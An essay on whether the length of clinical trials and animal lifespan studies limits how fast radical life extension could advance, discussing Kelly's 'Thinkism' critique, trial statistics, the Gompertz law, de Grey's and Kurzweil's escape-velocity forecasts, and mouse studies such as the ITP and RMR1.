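# Clinical Trials and Aging Studies as Limits on the Speed of Radical Life Extension

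## Kelly's objection and how long a trial has to last

Radical life extension means extending human lives well beyond the longest on record, about 122 years. No existing treatment comes close to doing this. Aging researchers are working on drugs, gene therapies and cell therapies that might slow or repair the damage that builds up in an aging body. To find out whether one of these treatments lengthens life, doctors have to give it to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare how long the two groups live. This comparison takes wall-clock time, which is calendar time that passes in the world rather than time spent thinking or computing.

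If machines come to out-think every biologist, ideas for treatments may arrive quickly, and testing would then limit how fast life extension advances. Biology determines part of a trial's length. The rest depends on how many people take part, who pays and what regulators require, all of which can change. Life extension may therefore advance a good deal faster than the length of today's trials suggests, depending on how much of that length is biological.

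### The argument of "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in his September 2008 blog post *Thinkism* to the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI improves itself and then solves the remaining technical problems almost at once. In the version he quotes, the AI designs artificial proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email, and has a working nanodevice days later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped to live until 2045 and have such an AI keep him from dying. Kelly used "thinkism" to mean the belief behind these predictions, that enough intelligence solves a problem by itself.

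Kelly argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it does not yet contain the necessary facts. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and he thinks aging research needs experiments in the same way. Experiments on living things take "years, or months, or at least days", and nobody can speed them up, because the cell metabolism under study runs at its own slow rate.

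Kelly expects people to build simulated cells, which could run many times faster than real ones. He argues that they won't remove the wait for experiments, because somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells, and the check runs at the speed of the real cells.

Kelly accepts that a smarter-than-human machine may well exist before 2045. He has "no doubt" that it would accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask. He denies only that the results would be instant. He thinks immortality would still take many generations of experiments on living organisms, "not even to mention humans".

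This seems right against an instant Singularity, but it is a much weaker objection to slower forecasts. Someone who expects aging to be solved in twenty years can accept all of Kelly's premises, because knowing that an experiment takes somewhere between days and years barely limits the forecast without knowing how many experiments must be done in sequence. Kelly doesn't give that number. Apart from the passing mention of humans, he also says nothing about clinical trials, which is odd because they would support his argument best. A biologist who finds a cell culture too slow can look for cells that divide faster, but a trial of human lifespan has to wait to see how long people live, and researchers can't switch to humans who age faster.

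### Replies and restatements

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

On the first point, the essay gives examples of people who had what they needed for a discovery but took centuries to make it. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and became common around 1280, but no one saw a cell for almost four more centuries. People can also infer a lot from very little information. In one experiment, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels. A better mind might therefore learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. The essay adds that Kelly may have required more knowledge than is necessary, because doctors might repair the damage of aging faster than it accumulates without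 fully understanding the cell.

On the second question, it proposes running experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. Its best example is a screening robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests building chemical networks that mimic a cell's processes at higher speed, but it names none.

These are good answers to a shortage of ideas or laboratory workers, but they help less when an outcome is slow to appear. The robot can run 1,536 tests in the time of one, but each test still takes as long as before, and 1,536 parallel trials of a drug whose benefit appears after five years would all report after five years. Choosing experiments well reduces the number of rounds, which could matter enormously if the alternative is ten failed trials in a row, but it doesn't shorten the last round. *Think Twice*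 also imagines a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, which would experience as much time in about two hours as has passed since the founding of Rome. To that mind, a five-year trial would seem to last fifty million years. The essay also accepts Kelly's premise that physical experiments must verify a simulation before anyone relies on it. A reader of *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong raised the remaining worry that as civilization speeds up, its slowest parts will hold it back.

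In April 2017, Kelly restated his case in a longer essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, and said more about simulation. He argued that a model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He acknowledged that simplified models help researchers discard unpromising paths.

Omissions undermine a model's prediction only if the omitted part affects the answer. An astronomer's model of a planet's orbit leaves out nearly everything about the planet and still predicts its position centuries ahead. For a new treatment in an aging body, nobody knows beforehand which omissions matter. The objection therefore depends on Kelly's older point that checking a model against the real thing takes as long as the real thing takes. But once a model has passed many checks, researchers may trust it enough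 to skip some later ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, takes a similar position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though he is much more hopeful. He writes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that human studies often take years, or decades when the outcome is a long-term one, so some projects may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. But he lists constraints from humans separately from the speed of the physical world, and he blames bureaucracy and regulation for adding unnecessary time to trials. He also expects the short-run limits to loosen over time, because intelligence might find laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or improve the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary. This is a better frame than Kelly's because it separates delays by their source.

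### What a trial measures

Human testing of a new treatment usually goes through three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it while doctors watch for harm and settle on a dose. In phase 2, researchers look for first signs of benefit, commonly in a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they seek proof in a larger group, normally by randomly assigning people to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that the two groups differ only by chance and by what they receive. Each phase depends on the one before, so they mostly run one after another and their durations add up.

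A trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge the treatment, such as death, a fracture, a heart attack or a value in the blood. For life extension, the natural endpoint is death from any cause, which is unambiguous but takes a long time to observe. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of how patients feel, function or survive, because researchers expect it to predict that outcome. Blood pressure, for instance, can be a surrogate for strokes. Surrogates are a kind of biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological state, but most biomarkers have not been shown to predict outcomes reliably enough to serve as surrogates. A good surrogate can cut the wait for results from years to months, but a bad one can mislead doctors into giving a harmful drug, as happened with certain heart-rhythm drugs.

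Trials that count deaths usually report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die. *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* defines the ratio in the standard way, as the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the treatment has no effect on the death rate. A ratio of 0.8 means treated people die at 80% of the control group's rate, and 0.5 means they die at 50% of it.

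### Where the time goes

The duration of a single trial has five parts, some of which overlap.

To recruit participants, investigators first have to open hospitals or clinics as trial sites, find people who qualify and persuade them to join. They then have to wait through the treatment lag, the time between starting a treatment and its first effect on the outcome. A drug that slows the hardening of arteries, for example, will not prevent heart attacks in its first week. After that, they wait for enough deaths or other outcomes to tell a real difference from luck. They also keep following participants to check for harm, sometimes well past the main result. Finally, regulators review the data and decide whether doctors may use the treatment.

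How long recruitment takes depends almost entirely on money and organisation, and how long review takes depends on institutions. The lag depends on biology. The wait for events is partly biological, since it depends on how fast people die as well as how many are in the trial. Safety follow-up is also partly biological. A rare harm that strikes early will show up quickly if enough people take the drug, but even a very large trial can't detect in year two a harm that takes six years to develop.

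A trial design in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* shows how much of a trial's length can be organisational. It borrows its assumptions from HF-ACTION, a heart failure trial, and plans three years of steady recruitment followed by one more year of observation. The first patient is followed for four years and the last for one, so the average is 2.5 years. If everybody joined on the first day, the same average follow-up would take only 2.5 years, so slow recruitment adds a year and a half, more than a third of the four-year total.

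### How many deaths a trial needs

One formula connects the size of an effect with the number of deaths that a trial must record to detect it. For two groups of equal size it is

d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

where d is the number of deaths in both groups together, HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The term z₁ reflects the accepted error rate, the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. At the usual 5%, counting errors in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. The term z₂ reflects the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and for a power of 90% it is 1.28.

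With equal groups, a trial that records d deaths estimates ln HR with a standard error of about 2/√d. For the trial to have a good chance of detecting the true effect, that effect must be at least z₁ + z₂ standard errors from zero. Setting |ln HR| equal to (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√d and solving for d gives the formula. The general version, called Schoenfeld's formula, replaces the 4 with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in one group. Equal groups therefore need the fewest deaths, and a trial that puts two people on the drug for each one on placebo needs 12.5% more.

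Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.8 takes about 844 deaths. (A table in *An approach to trial design and analysis* has 845, which is the same result rounded up.) Detecting a ratio of 0.5 takes about 88. The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so a trial of 500 people needs as many deaths as a trial of 50,000, but the larger trial reaches that number sooner.

How soon a trial records enough deaths depends on the death rate. Suppose 10,000 people join on the same day, half of them get the drug, and 2% of the controls die each year, which is roughly the rate for people around 70 in rich countries. That means 100 deaths a year among the 5,000 controls. If the hazard ratio is 0.8, there are another 80 in the treated group, and the trial reaches the 844 deaths it needs after about 4.7 years. If the drug halves mortality, there are only 150 deaths a year in total, but the trial needs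 far fewer deaths to detect the effect and takes about seven months. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker drug and for a trial ten times as large.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Deaths per year among 10,000 people | Wait with 10,000 people | Wait with 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3,786 | 190 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 844 | 180 | 4.7 years | 5.6 months |
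| 0.5 | 88 | 150 | 7 months | 3 weeks |

This considerably weakens the idea that a mortality trial must take a decade. The time spent waiting for events depends largely on how many patients are enrolled, which in turn depends on money. A more powerful drug also shortens the wait, so an AI that designs a better drug directly speeds up the trial. Investigators can shorten the wait in a similar way by counting more kinds of event. The heart-failure design counts hospitalizations as well as deaths, and about 54% of its patients are expected to have one or the other during follow-up.

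The last cell of the table is doubtful, because hardly any treatment for aging would change who dies within three weeks. All these figures assume that the drug works at full strength from the first day. A lag makes the trial longer for two reasons. The lag period yields no useful evidence, and the deaths during it, which are equal in both groups, dilute the difference that appears later. If the drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 does nothing for the first two years, the trial of 10,000 people needs about 1,540 deaths and takes 8.3 years instead of 4.7 under the standard analysis, which weighs all deaths equally. The two-year lag therefore adds more than three and a half years to the trial.

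With 100,000 people the same trial is much shorter, at about 3.3 years, but no number of volunteers could bring it below two years. A statistician who knew the lag in advance could give the early deaths less weight and recover some of the lost time, but not those two years.

Enrolling more people doesn't show how long a benefit lasts either. A seven-month trial shows only that the drug works for seven months. The benefit might fade in the third year as the body adapts, or a harm might emerge in the fifth, and a seven-month trial would miss both, even with a million people.

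### What a quick success would prove

If a trial found within a year that a drug halves mortality, the result would be among the most important in the history of medicine, but it would still be a long way from radical life extension. The reason is a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Through most of adult life, the risk of dying rises exponentially with age, doubling about every eight years. This risk, or hazard, at age x is A·e^(Gx), where A sets the level and G, the rate of increase, is about 0.087 a year. Demographers dispute whether the rise slows at the very highest ages.

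(The law also corrects the table. Participants grow older during a trial, so their death rate climbs, while deaths shrink the group. With both effects included, the 4.7 years become about 4.1, and the 20 years for the weakest drug become about 13.)

If the risk of death doubles every eight years, a drug that halves it would give a 70-year-old about the same risk as a 62-year-old, and that risk would then rise at the usual pace. Remaining life expectancy would increase by somewhat less than eight years. A hazard ratio of 0.8 is equivalent to being about two and a half years younger. Halving the hazard does double median survival when the hazard is constant, as it may roughly be in trials in advanced cancer, and such settings are the source of the intuition that half the risk means twice the life. Over a whole life the hazard keeps rising, which removes most of that benefit. Moving a typical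 death from 82 to past 122 by lowering risk alone would take five halvings, or a hazard ratio of about 0.03 sustained for decades.

The other route is to slow the rise in the risk of death with age, and here a short trial would understate the benefit rather than overstate it. If a treatment stopped aging completely, a 70-year-old's risk of death would stay constant. After one year the control group's risk would have risen by about 9%, and the hazard ratio at that moment would be 0.92. It would fall to 0.65 after five years and 0.5 after eight. In the trial of 10,000 people, the standard test would need nearly five years to detect the effect, longer than for an ordinary drug that cut everybody's risk by a fifth from the start. With 100,000 people, it would still need a little over two years.

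The average hazard ratio at that point would be about 0.8, whether the treatment had abolished aging or was a drug worth two and a half years. To tell the two apart, the investigators would have to keep following the survivors to see whether the ratio kept falling or stayed at 0.8.

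## Kurzweil's and de Grey's forecasts of longevity escape velocity

A drug that halves the death rate gives a 70-year-old roughly the risk of a 62-year-old. Eight years is far short of radical life extension, but it might be enough if a better drug arrives in that time, and another after it. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. People who reached it in good health would not need a complete cure for aging, as long as medicine kept improving fast enough.

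The biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey developed the idea of longevity escape velocity, and Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known predictions of when it will be reached. Slow testing would weaken one of their arguments much more than the other.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

De Grey, in *Escape Velocity* (2004), defined the threshold by death rates. If medicine cut the risk of dying at every age by enough each year to cancel the Gompertz rise, people would get older while their risk stayed the same. Someone whose yearly risk is h₀ today has, after t years, a risk of

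h(t) = h₀ · e^((G − r)t)

where G is Gompertz's 0.087 a year and r is the rate at which progress lowers the risk. The two cancel when death rates fall by 8.3% a year. De Grey uses a round 10%. He complained that the economists whose book he was reviewing had not considered falls of more than 2%.

If r stays above G forever, the risks of death in all future years add up to a finite number, and the chance of never dying is e^(−h₀/(r − G)). If the risk at each age falls by 10% a year starting today, and the current risk at age 70 is 2% a year, a 70-year-old has a 34% chance of never dying. A 50-year-old has an 83% chance, and a 90-year-old about one in 500. This steep drop with age explains de Grey's claim that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

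In the same model, if death rates start falling ten years later, the 70-year-old's chance drops from 34% to 5%, and the 50-year-old's from 83% to 60%. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on the small gap between r and G. A yearly fall of 12%, for example, would give the 70-year-old a 61% chance. Nobody has seen death rates fall this fast for long, either. But the percentages show why a decade of trials before the first therapy matters much more to people who are already old than to everyone else.

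Slow trials are less of an obstacle once progress is under way. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 offsets about 2.6 years of aging, so escape velocity would require one such drug every 2.6 years, each adding its full effect to the others. If each drug took ten years to develop, four would have to be in development at any time, and all four would have to work. If more failed, more would have to be developed in parallel, which would cost more money but take no longer. The difficulty is finding dozens of drugs whose effects add up.

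### The 30-year argument

De Grey wants to repair the damage that aging leaves in the body rather than count on a stream of ordinary drugs. He sorts this damage into seven kinds, including lost cells, toxic cells, mutations, and waste that collects inside and between cells. His fullest account of the timing is *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), which he wrote for a conference in 2005.

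De Grey supposes that the first therapies remove about half of each kind of damage from a middle-aged person, meaning someone with about 25 years left to live. This person would become biologically 15 to 20 years younger and then age at about half the old rate, so returning to their original biological age would take about 30 years. Someone treated at 60 would be biologically 60 again at 90, and would need better therapies by then.

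Thirty years is enough for two successive development cycles of 15 years each. A second-generation therapy could fail completely in its trials, and a replacement started only after that failure could still arrive in time. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), de Grey used a tighter example. People of 60 receive the first therapy in 2031 and are back at a biological 60 in 2051, when they are 80. That leaves room for one 15-year cycle and five years of slippage, and a failed trial would probably be fatal to the plan. (Mice would need their second therapy after about two years, which is why he thinks people can reach escape velocity and mice can't.)

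The second therapy has to be better than the first because the mix of damage changes. At 60, a person has 60 years' worth of "easy" damage, which the first therapy can remove, and 60 years' worth of "difficult" damage, which it can't. If the person is treated then, by 80 they have 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 of difficult damage. Repeating the old therapy might give ten years instead of 20, and a third round even less.

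De Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix modelled how fast the therapies must improve, and found that their efficacy must double about every 40 years at first, and more slowly later. By doubling, de Grey means halving the damage that the therapies still can't repair. At that rate, a 15-year cycle would have to shrink the unrepairable damage by only about 23%. Only the average rate matters, so a therapy that comes early can make up for one that comes late.

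This is a modest requirement, if the model is right. De Grey's argument that medicine will meet it is less convincing, because it rests on the history of technology. He notes that people failed to fly for centuries, but Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the first commercial jet came 22 years after that, and Concorde 20 years later. He concludes that a first breakthrough is hard to predict but later refinements come fairly steadily. But someone refining a rejuvenation therapy may wait years for each result, while an aircraft engineer learns within hours whether a new wing works. Concorde is also an awkward example, since by 2007 it had been out of service for four years and no faster airliner had replaced it.

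### Testing the first therapy and its successors

All of this starts only once a first therapy exists and doctors have good reason to believe in it. A trial could quickly show that the therapy works. Making 60-year-olds biologically 15 years younger would cut their death rate to about 27% of normal. A trial could detect so large an effect after about 25 deaths. With 10,000 participants, that many deaths would occur in under six months, provided the therapy worked from the first day.

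That trial would test all the repairs together. If investigators tested the seven kinds of repair one at a time, and each contributed an equal share of the benefit, each would have a hazard ratio of about 0.83. To detect the effect of any one repair, investigators would have to follow the same 10,000 people for about ten years, or 100,000 people for about a year and a half. A single repair might well have a smaller effect, because the other six kinds of damage would still kill people. De Grey calls aging "irreducibly multifaceted" and expects the repairs to work jointly. His program therefore suits a trial of the whole combination, but a regulator would probably want to know first what each repair does and whether it is safe.

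A quick trial would also leave the length of the benefit unknown, and de Grey's schedule depends on that length. Suppose the therapy makes people biologically 15 years younger. They would return to their original biological age in 15 years if they then aged at the normal rate, or in 30 if the therapy also halved that rate. Five years into the trial, about 17 of the 5,000 treated people would be dying each year in the first case and about 14 in the second. It would take many years to tell the two cases apart, and until then nobody would know whether the next therapy was due in 15 years or 30. Measurements of the damage itself might settle the question sooner, if they proved reliable.

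The later therapies raise a different problem, which is that there would be few or no people old enough to test them on. De Grey accepts that as doctors fix some aspects of aging, new ones will appear that nobody has lived long enough to suffer from. In the 30-year version, the second therapy is due at 90, and investigators could test it on ordinary 90-year-olds. There are plenty of them, and by his accounting they have as much difficult damage as someone who had the first therapy at 60. The third therapy is due at about 120, an age almost nobody reaches, and the fourth at about 150, an age nobody has reached.

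From then on, new kinds of damage would appear first in the oldest patients, and researchers could start on a remedy only once they saw the damage or guessed at it from animals. A person ten years younger would have ten years' warning. De Grey expects researchers to anticipate these changes further and further in advance, but he gives no method. The objection is serious for the oldest patients, but it does little to weaken a forecast for the next few decades, because it applies only some 60 years after the first therapy.

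### Kurzweil's bridges and the year 2032

Kurzweil describes the route as a series of bridges, each of which keeps people alive until the next is ready. The first is healthy living with existing medicine, and the second is new drugs from biotechnology. Kurzweil (2024) sets out the other two in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He predicts that in the 2030s nanorobots in the blood will destroy pathogens and take over much of the organs' work, and that by the end of that decade they will largely overcome disease and aging. He expects people to start backing up their minds in the mid-2040s.

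Kurzweil places escape velocity at the start of the third bridge, but the dates he gives for it vary. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024 he said 2029, according to Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book critical of technological futurism. That June he told a radio interviewer "somewhere between 2029 and 2035", according to the transcript in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). The book extract from the same month gives "around 2030".

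News reports in June 2026, including one in Business Today, gave the year as 2032. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* notes that the claim was old and that a clip of it had spread. Kurzweil had said "by around 2032" in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* includes. The 2032 date is in the middle of the range he gave in June 2024, but three years later than the one he gave at South by Southwest.

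The year 2032 is about six years from October 2026. Business Today writes that a treatment often takes more than a decade to get from the laboratory to patients, but that figure is loose and includes laboratory work as well as trials. The length of a phase 3 trial is a firmer comparison. A trial of 10,000 people around 70 needs more than four years to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8, without counting recruitment, the two earlier phases or the regulator's review. A drug would have to be about ready for phase 3 today to have a proven effect on mortality by 2032. Even then, people would gain two and a half years once, while Kurzweil's forecast requires a gain of one year every year.

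Kurzweil's date depends on not having to wait for human trials. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulated trials will produce key safety and efficacy data within hours. If they don't, the therapies for 2032 would have to come from drugs already well into human testing, and none of those has been shown to slow human aging.

Slow trials weaken de Grey's argument much less than Kurzweil's, which allows about six years in total. If every trial took a decade, de Grey's first therapy would arrive a decade later, and many people who might otherwise have lived to receive it would die. But those who received it would then have up to 30 years before they needed the next therapy, which would leave time for a ten-year trial.

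Kurzweil's forecast could still come true if people took treatments before anyone had proved them. He promises escape velocity only to the "most diligent and informed people", and some of them might pass the threshold in 2032 this way without knowing it. But they could not tell a treatment that adds 20 years from one that adds nothing or causes cancer in year eight, so the forecast would be nearly useless to them as medical advice.

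### The forecasts so far

The table lists dated forecasts from de Grey's papers of 2004 to 2007 and from Kurzweil's books, interviews and talks.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Grey, 2004 | Treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through life, given about $100 million a year | 2014 | Missed |
| de Grey, 2004 | Effective rejuvenation therapies for people | Probably not before 2029, possibly 2104 | Not yet due |
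| de Grey, 2005 | A 50% chance of first-generation human therapies, if early funding is good | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| de Grey, 2007 | Therapies in mice in "a decade or so", in people perhaps a decade or two later | About 2017 for mice, 2027 to 2037 for people | Missed for mice, not yet due for people |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nanotechnology that can make almost any physical product | The 2020s | No such device yet |
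| Kurzweil, 2009 | Technology able to return him to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Escape velocity, in three versions | 2029, about 2030, or 2029 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Disease and aging largely overcome | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2025 | Escape velocity | About 2032 | Not yet due |

Only three of the forecasts have reached their target dates. None was right, but they don't all count equally. De Grey made his 2004 forecast conditional on a level of funding he never had, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the science was feasible. The condition also made the forecast hard to refute, which is a separate weakness. He gave a wide range of dates for humans from the start. In 2004 he wrote that the wait "could certainly be 100 years", a caution that most retellings of his views leave out.

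Kurzweil, who is 78, attached no such condition to his 2009 forecast, as Becker reports it, and the forecast plainly failed. His defenders point to his record in computing. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. He has put his own accuracy at 86%, though Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Success in predicting computing is weak evidence that he can predict medicine. He derives most of his predictions from a chart of how much computation a dollar buys, which has risen steadily since 1939. He has no comparable chart for years of life, and in the closest equivalent, the record of life expectancy, gains have been slowing.

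### Five months a year

Kurzweil also makes a claim about the present that demographers can check. In 2024 and 2025 he said that a diligent person who lives through a year gets back about four months of life expectancy from scientific progress. By June 2026, Business Today was reporting the figure as five months. The yearly gain would have to grow by about 16% a year to rise from five months to twelve by 2032.

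People "get back" several months of life expectancy a year even when medicine doesn't improve. The average for 70-year-olds includes those who will die at 70. Anyone who reaches 71 has avoided that, so their remaining life expectancy has fallen by less than a year. With a 2% risk of dying at 70 that rises by 9% a year, life expectancy is 16.1 more years at 70 and 15.4 at 71. The survivor therefore gets back about four months, and at 78, Kurzweil's age, a little over five. Kurzweil doesn't explain how he calculates his figures, so their match with these may be a coincidence. To measure medical progress, one has to compare people of the same age in different years, or people born in different years.

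Four months a year was once about right for the worldwide gain in life expectancy. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy*, estimated that the yearly gain in 166 countries fell from 5.9 months to 4.0 between 1950 and 2010. Much of the gain came from more children surviving, which does not help an adult trying to live until 2032.

The richest countries are a better test of what advanced medicine can do. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They compared gains in life expectancy with a benchmark of 0.3 years per calendar year, or 3.6 months, which is roughly the pace of the 20th century. They call gains at this rate "radical life extension", a far weaker sense of the phrase than living past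 122. Gains slowed in all of these places except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. A gain of four or five months a year would therefore exceed a benchmark that most of these populations have fallen below.

According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Olshansky's group also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in deaths from all causes, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut. The figure for men is close to de Grey's 10%. At escape velocity, medicine would have to achieve similar reductions every year.

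Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured life expectancy by year of birth rather than by calendar year. In the leading countries, it rose by 0.46 years, or five and a half months, with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Most people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the researchers forecast their remaining deaths using six methods, which gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, or about two and a half to three and a half months, per birth year. Kurzweil's five months is close to the gain for the earlier group but above all six forecasts for the later one.

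Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods did underestimate the gains, but for the leading countries the error was never large enough to explain the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, because so few of them now die that there is little left to gain. This part of the slowdown doesn't depend on forecasts, since deaths at those ages are already recorded.

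For someone already in middle age, the most relevant figure in the researchers' breakdown for Switzerland is the gain from lower mortality after 60. This was about 0.11 years per birth year in the older group and is forecast to be 0.09, or about one month, in the younger group. That is close to a living person's yearly gain, though not quite the same. Doubling the forecast pace of improvement raised it to two and a half months, half of what Kurzweil says people already get. Starting from one month, the gain would have to grow by about 50% a year to reach twelve months by 2032.

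Kurzweil can answer that he means diligent people, who probably do live longer than average. In the United States in 2014, men in the top 1% of earners lived almost 15 years longer than those in the bottom 1%. But his claim is about how much life expectancy rises each year, not how high it is for healthy or wealthy people. He offers no evidence that it rises by five months a year for anyone.

A better reply is that past trends give little information about therapies that nobody has used yet. A demographer in 1900 could not have predicted antibiotics from death records. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, argues that retrospective data can't show whether new medicine will extend life past the present limit. Andrade and colleagues list medical breakthroughs among the events that could upset their forecasts, and Olshansky's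 group writes that the limits "are not brick walls". De Grey went further and complained, in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, that Olshansky's title calls breakthroughs implausible without giving any basis.

De Grey has a point about the title, and he defends his own forecasts fairly well. He never claimed that lifespans would rise much before the first repair therapies arrived, so he would expect flat trends. His reply doesn't help Kurzweil as much, because Kurzweil says that the acceleration has already begun. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already born would live to 150, told the same publication that the new data changed nothing about the bet. Both men had agreed from the start that Austad would win only if there was a breakthrough against aging itself, probably by the middle of this century.

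## Lifespan studies in mice, dogs and monkeys

A breakthrough like the one Austad has bet on would probably appear first in animals, because they die sooner than people. Researchers can treat a group of middle-aged mice and record the last death about two years later. A large trial in old dogs will take more than five years, and two studies in monkeys took over twenty. Such studies measure lifespan directly, so researchers don't have to infer a long-term benefit from a short-term one. They also give some idea of how many experiments must be done in sequence, which is the number missing from Kelly's argument.

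### Mice at three sites

The US National Institute on Aging runs the Interventions Testing Program, which tests whether drugs lengthen the lives of mice. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas conduct each experiment at the same time, using the same protocol. If a drug works at only one site, the cause may be local, such as how staff handle the animals.

The program also breeds its own mice by crossing four inbred strains over two generations. Each mouse has its own mix of genes, and researchers can produce a similar population every year. Many laboratories instead use inbred strains, whose members are almost identical genetically and tend to die of the same few diseases. In those mice, researchers could mistake a drug that prevents one of those diseases for a drug against aging.

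The program's best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. It blocks mTOR, a protein that drives cell growth when food is plentiful. David Harrison and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2009 that rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at about 600 days old, or 20 months. The late start was unplanned. Rapamycin broke down in mouse food, and the mice grew old while the researchers developed a coating to protect it.

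In the Mouse Phenome Database's *ITP survival analysis*, the median untreated female lived 886 days and the median treated female 1,005, a gain of 13%. From the age when dosing began, the median female lived about 285 more days without the drug and 405 with it, a gain of roughly 40%.

The accident also saved time. The last treated female died about 25 months after her first dose. In the following year's mice, the researchers started rapamycin at nine months of age, and the last treated female died almost three years after her first dose. Starting earlier raised the gain in median lifespan only from 13% to 17%, according to the Mouse Phenome Database. With this drug at least, researchers can start with old mice and still see most of the gain.

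One round of testing is therefore fairly quick, but larger gains took several rounds. The Lifespan Research Institute's *A Drug Combo Increases Lifespan in Mice by Over 30%* reports that higher doses of rapamycin increased median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. The program later combined rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug. In the 2017 group, females that received both drugs from nine months of age had a median lifespan 28% above that of the controls, according to the Mouse Phenome Database. That group came twelve years after the first rapamycin group of 2005, when nobody had reason to choose the pair because nobody knew that either drug would lengthen a mouse's life.

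### Robust Mouse Rejuvenation

De Grey's current organisation, the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation, is trying to skip some of these rounds by testing several treatments together from the start. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* sets a target of adding at least 12 months to both mean and maximum lifespan. The mice must come from a strain that normally lives at least 30 months on average, and treatment must not start until they are 18 months old. Mice of that age have about a year left, so the treatment has to double their remaining life. *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, by de Grey, puts the gain from rapamycin alone at three to four months, which is consistent with the 119 days gained by the NIA's females. De Grey hopes that a full year would persuade the public to demand a "COVID-scale war on aging".

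The first study, RMR1, used 1,000 mice of an inbred strain, C57BL/6J, and four treatments:

- rapamycin, in the food throughout;
- a senolytic, which is a drug that kills senescent cells, the ones that have stopped dividing but stay in the tissue and inflame it;
- a gene therapy for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the protective ends of chromosomes;
- a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from young mice.

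Each sex had ten groups of 50 mice. One group received all four treatments, one received none, four received a single treatment, and four received all but one. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of giving each treatment alone and of leaving it out of the combination. Half of the untreated mice had sham injections and other dummy procedures, in case the handling affected how long they lived.

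The LEV Foundation (2023) announced the first treatments on 26 February 2023, when the oldest mice were 19 months old. The last mouse died almost two years later, on 12 February 2025. When it reported this death, the LEV Foundation (2025) called the outcome a "qualified win". De Grey meant that repair treatments started in middle age could add to one another's effect, but that the total gain was only about what calorie restriction, a reduced diet without malnutrition, had achieved for decades. More mice survived into old age, but the oldest did not live dramatically longer, and the study missed its target.

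Among females, nearly all the benefit seems to have come from rapamycin. Those that received only rapamycin survived almost as well as those that received all four treatments. The LEV Foundation (2024) reported that females given the other three treatments without rapamycin had a median lifespan just one week shorter than the group given all four. After that point they died quickly, and the last of them died at about the same age as the last untreated female.

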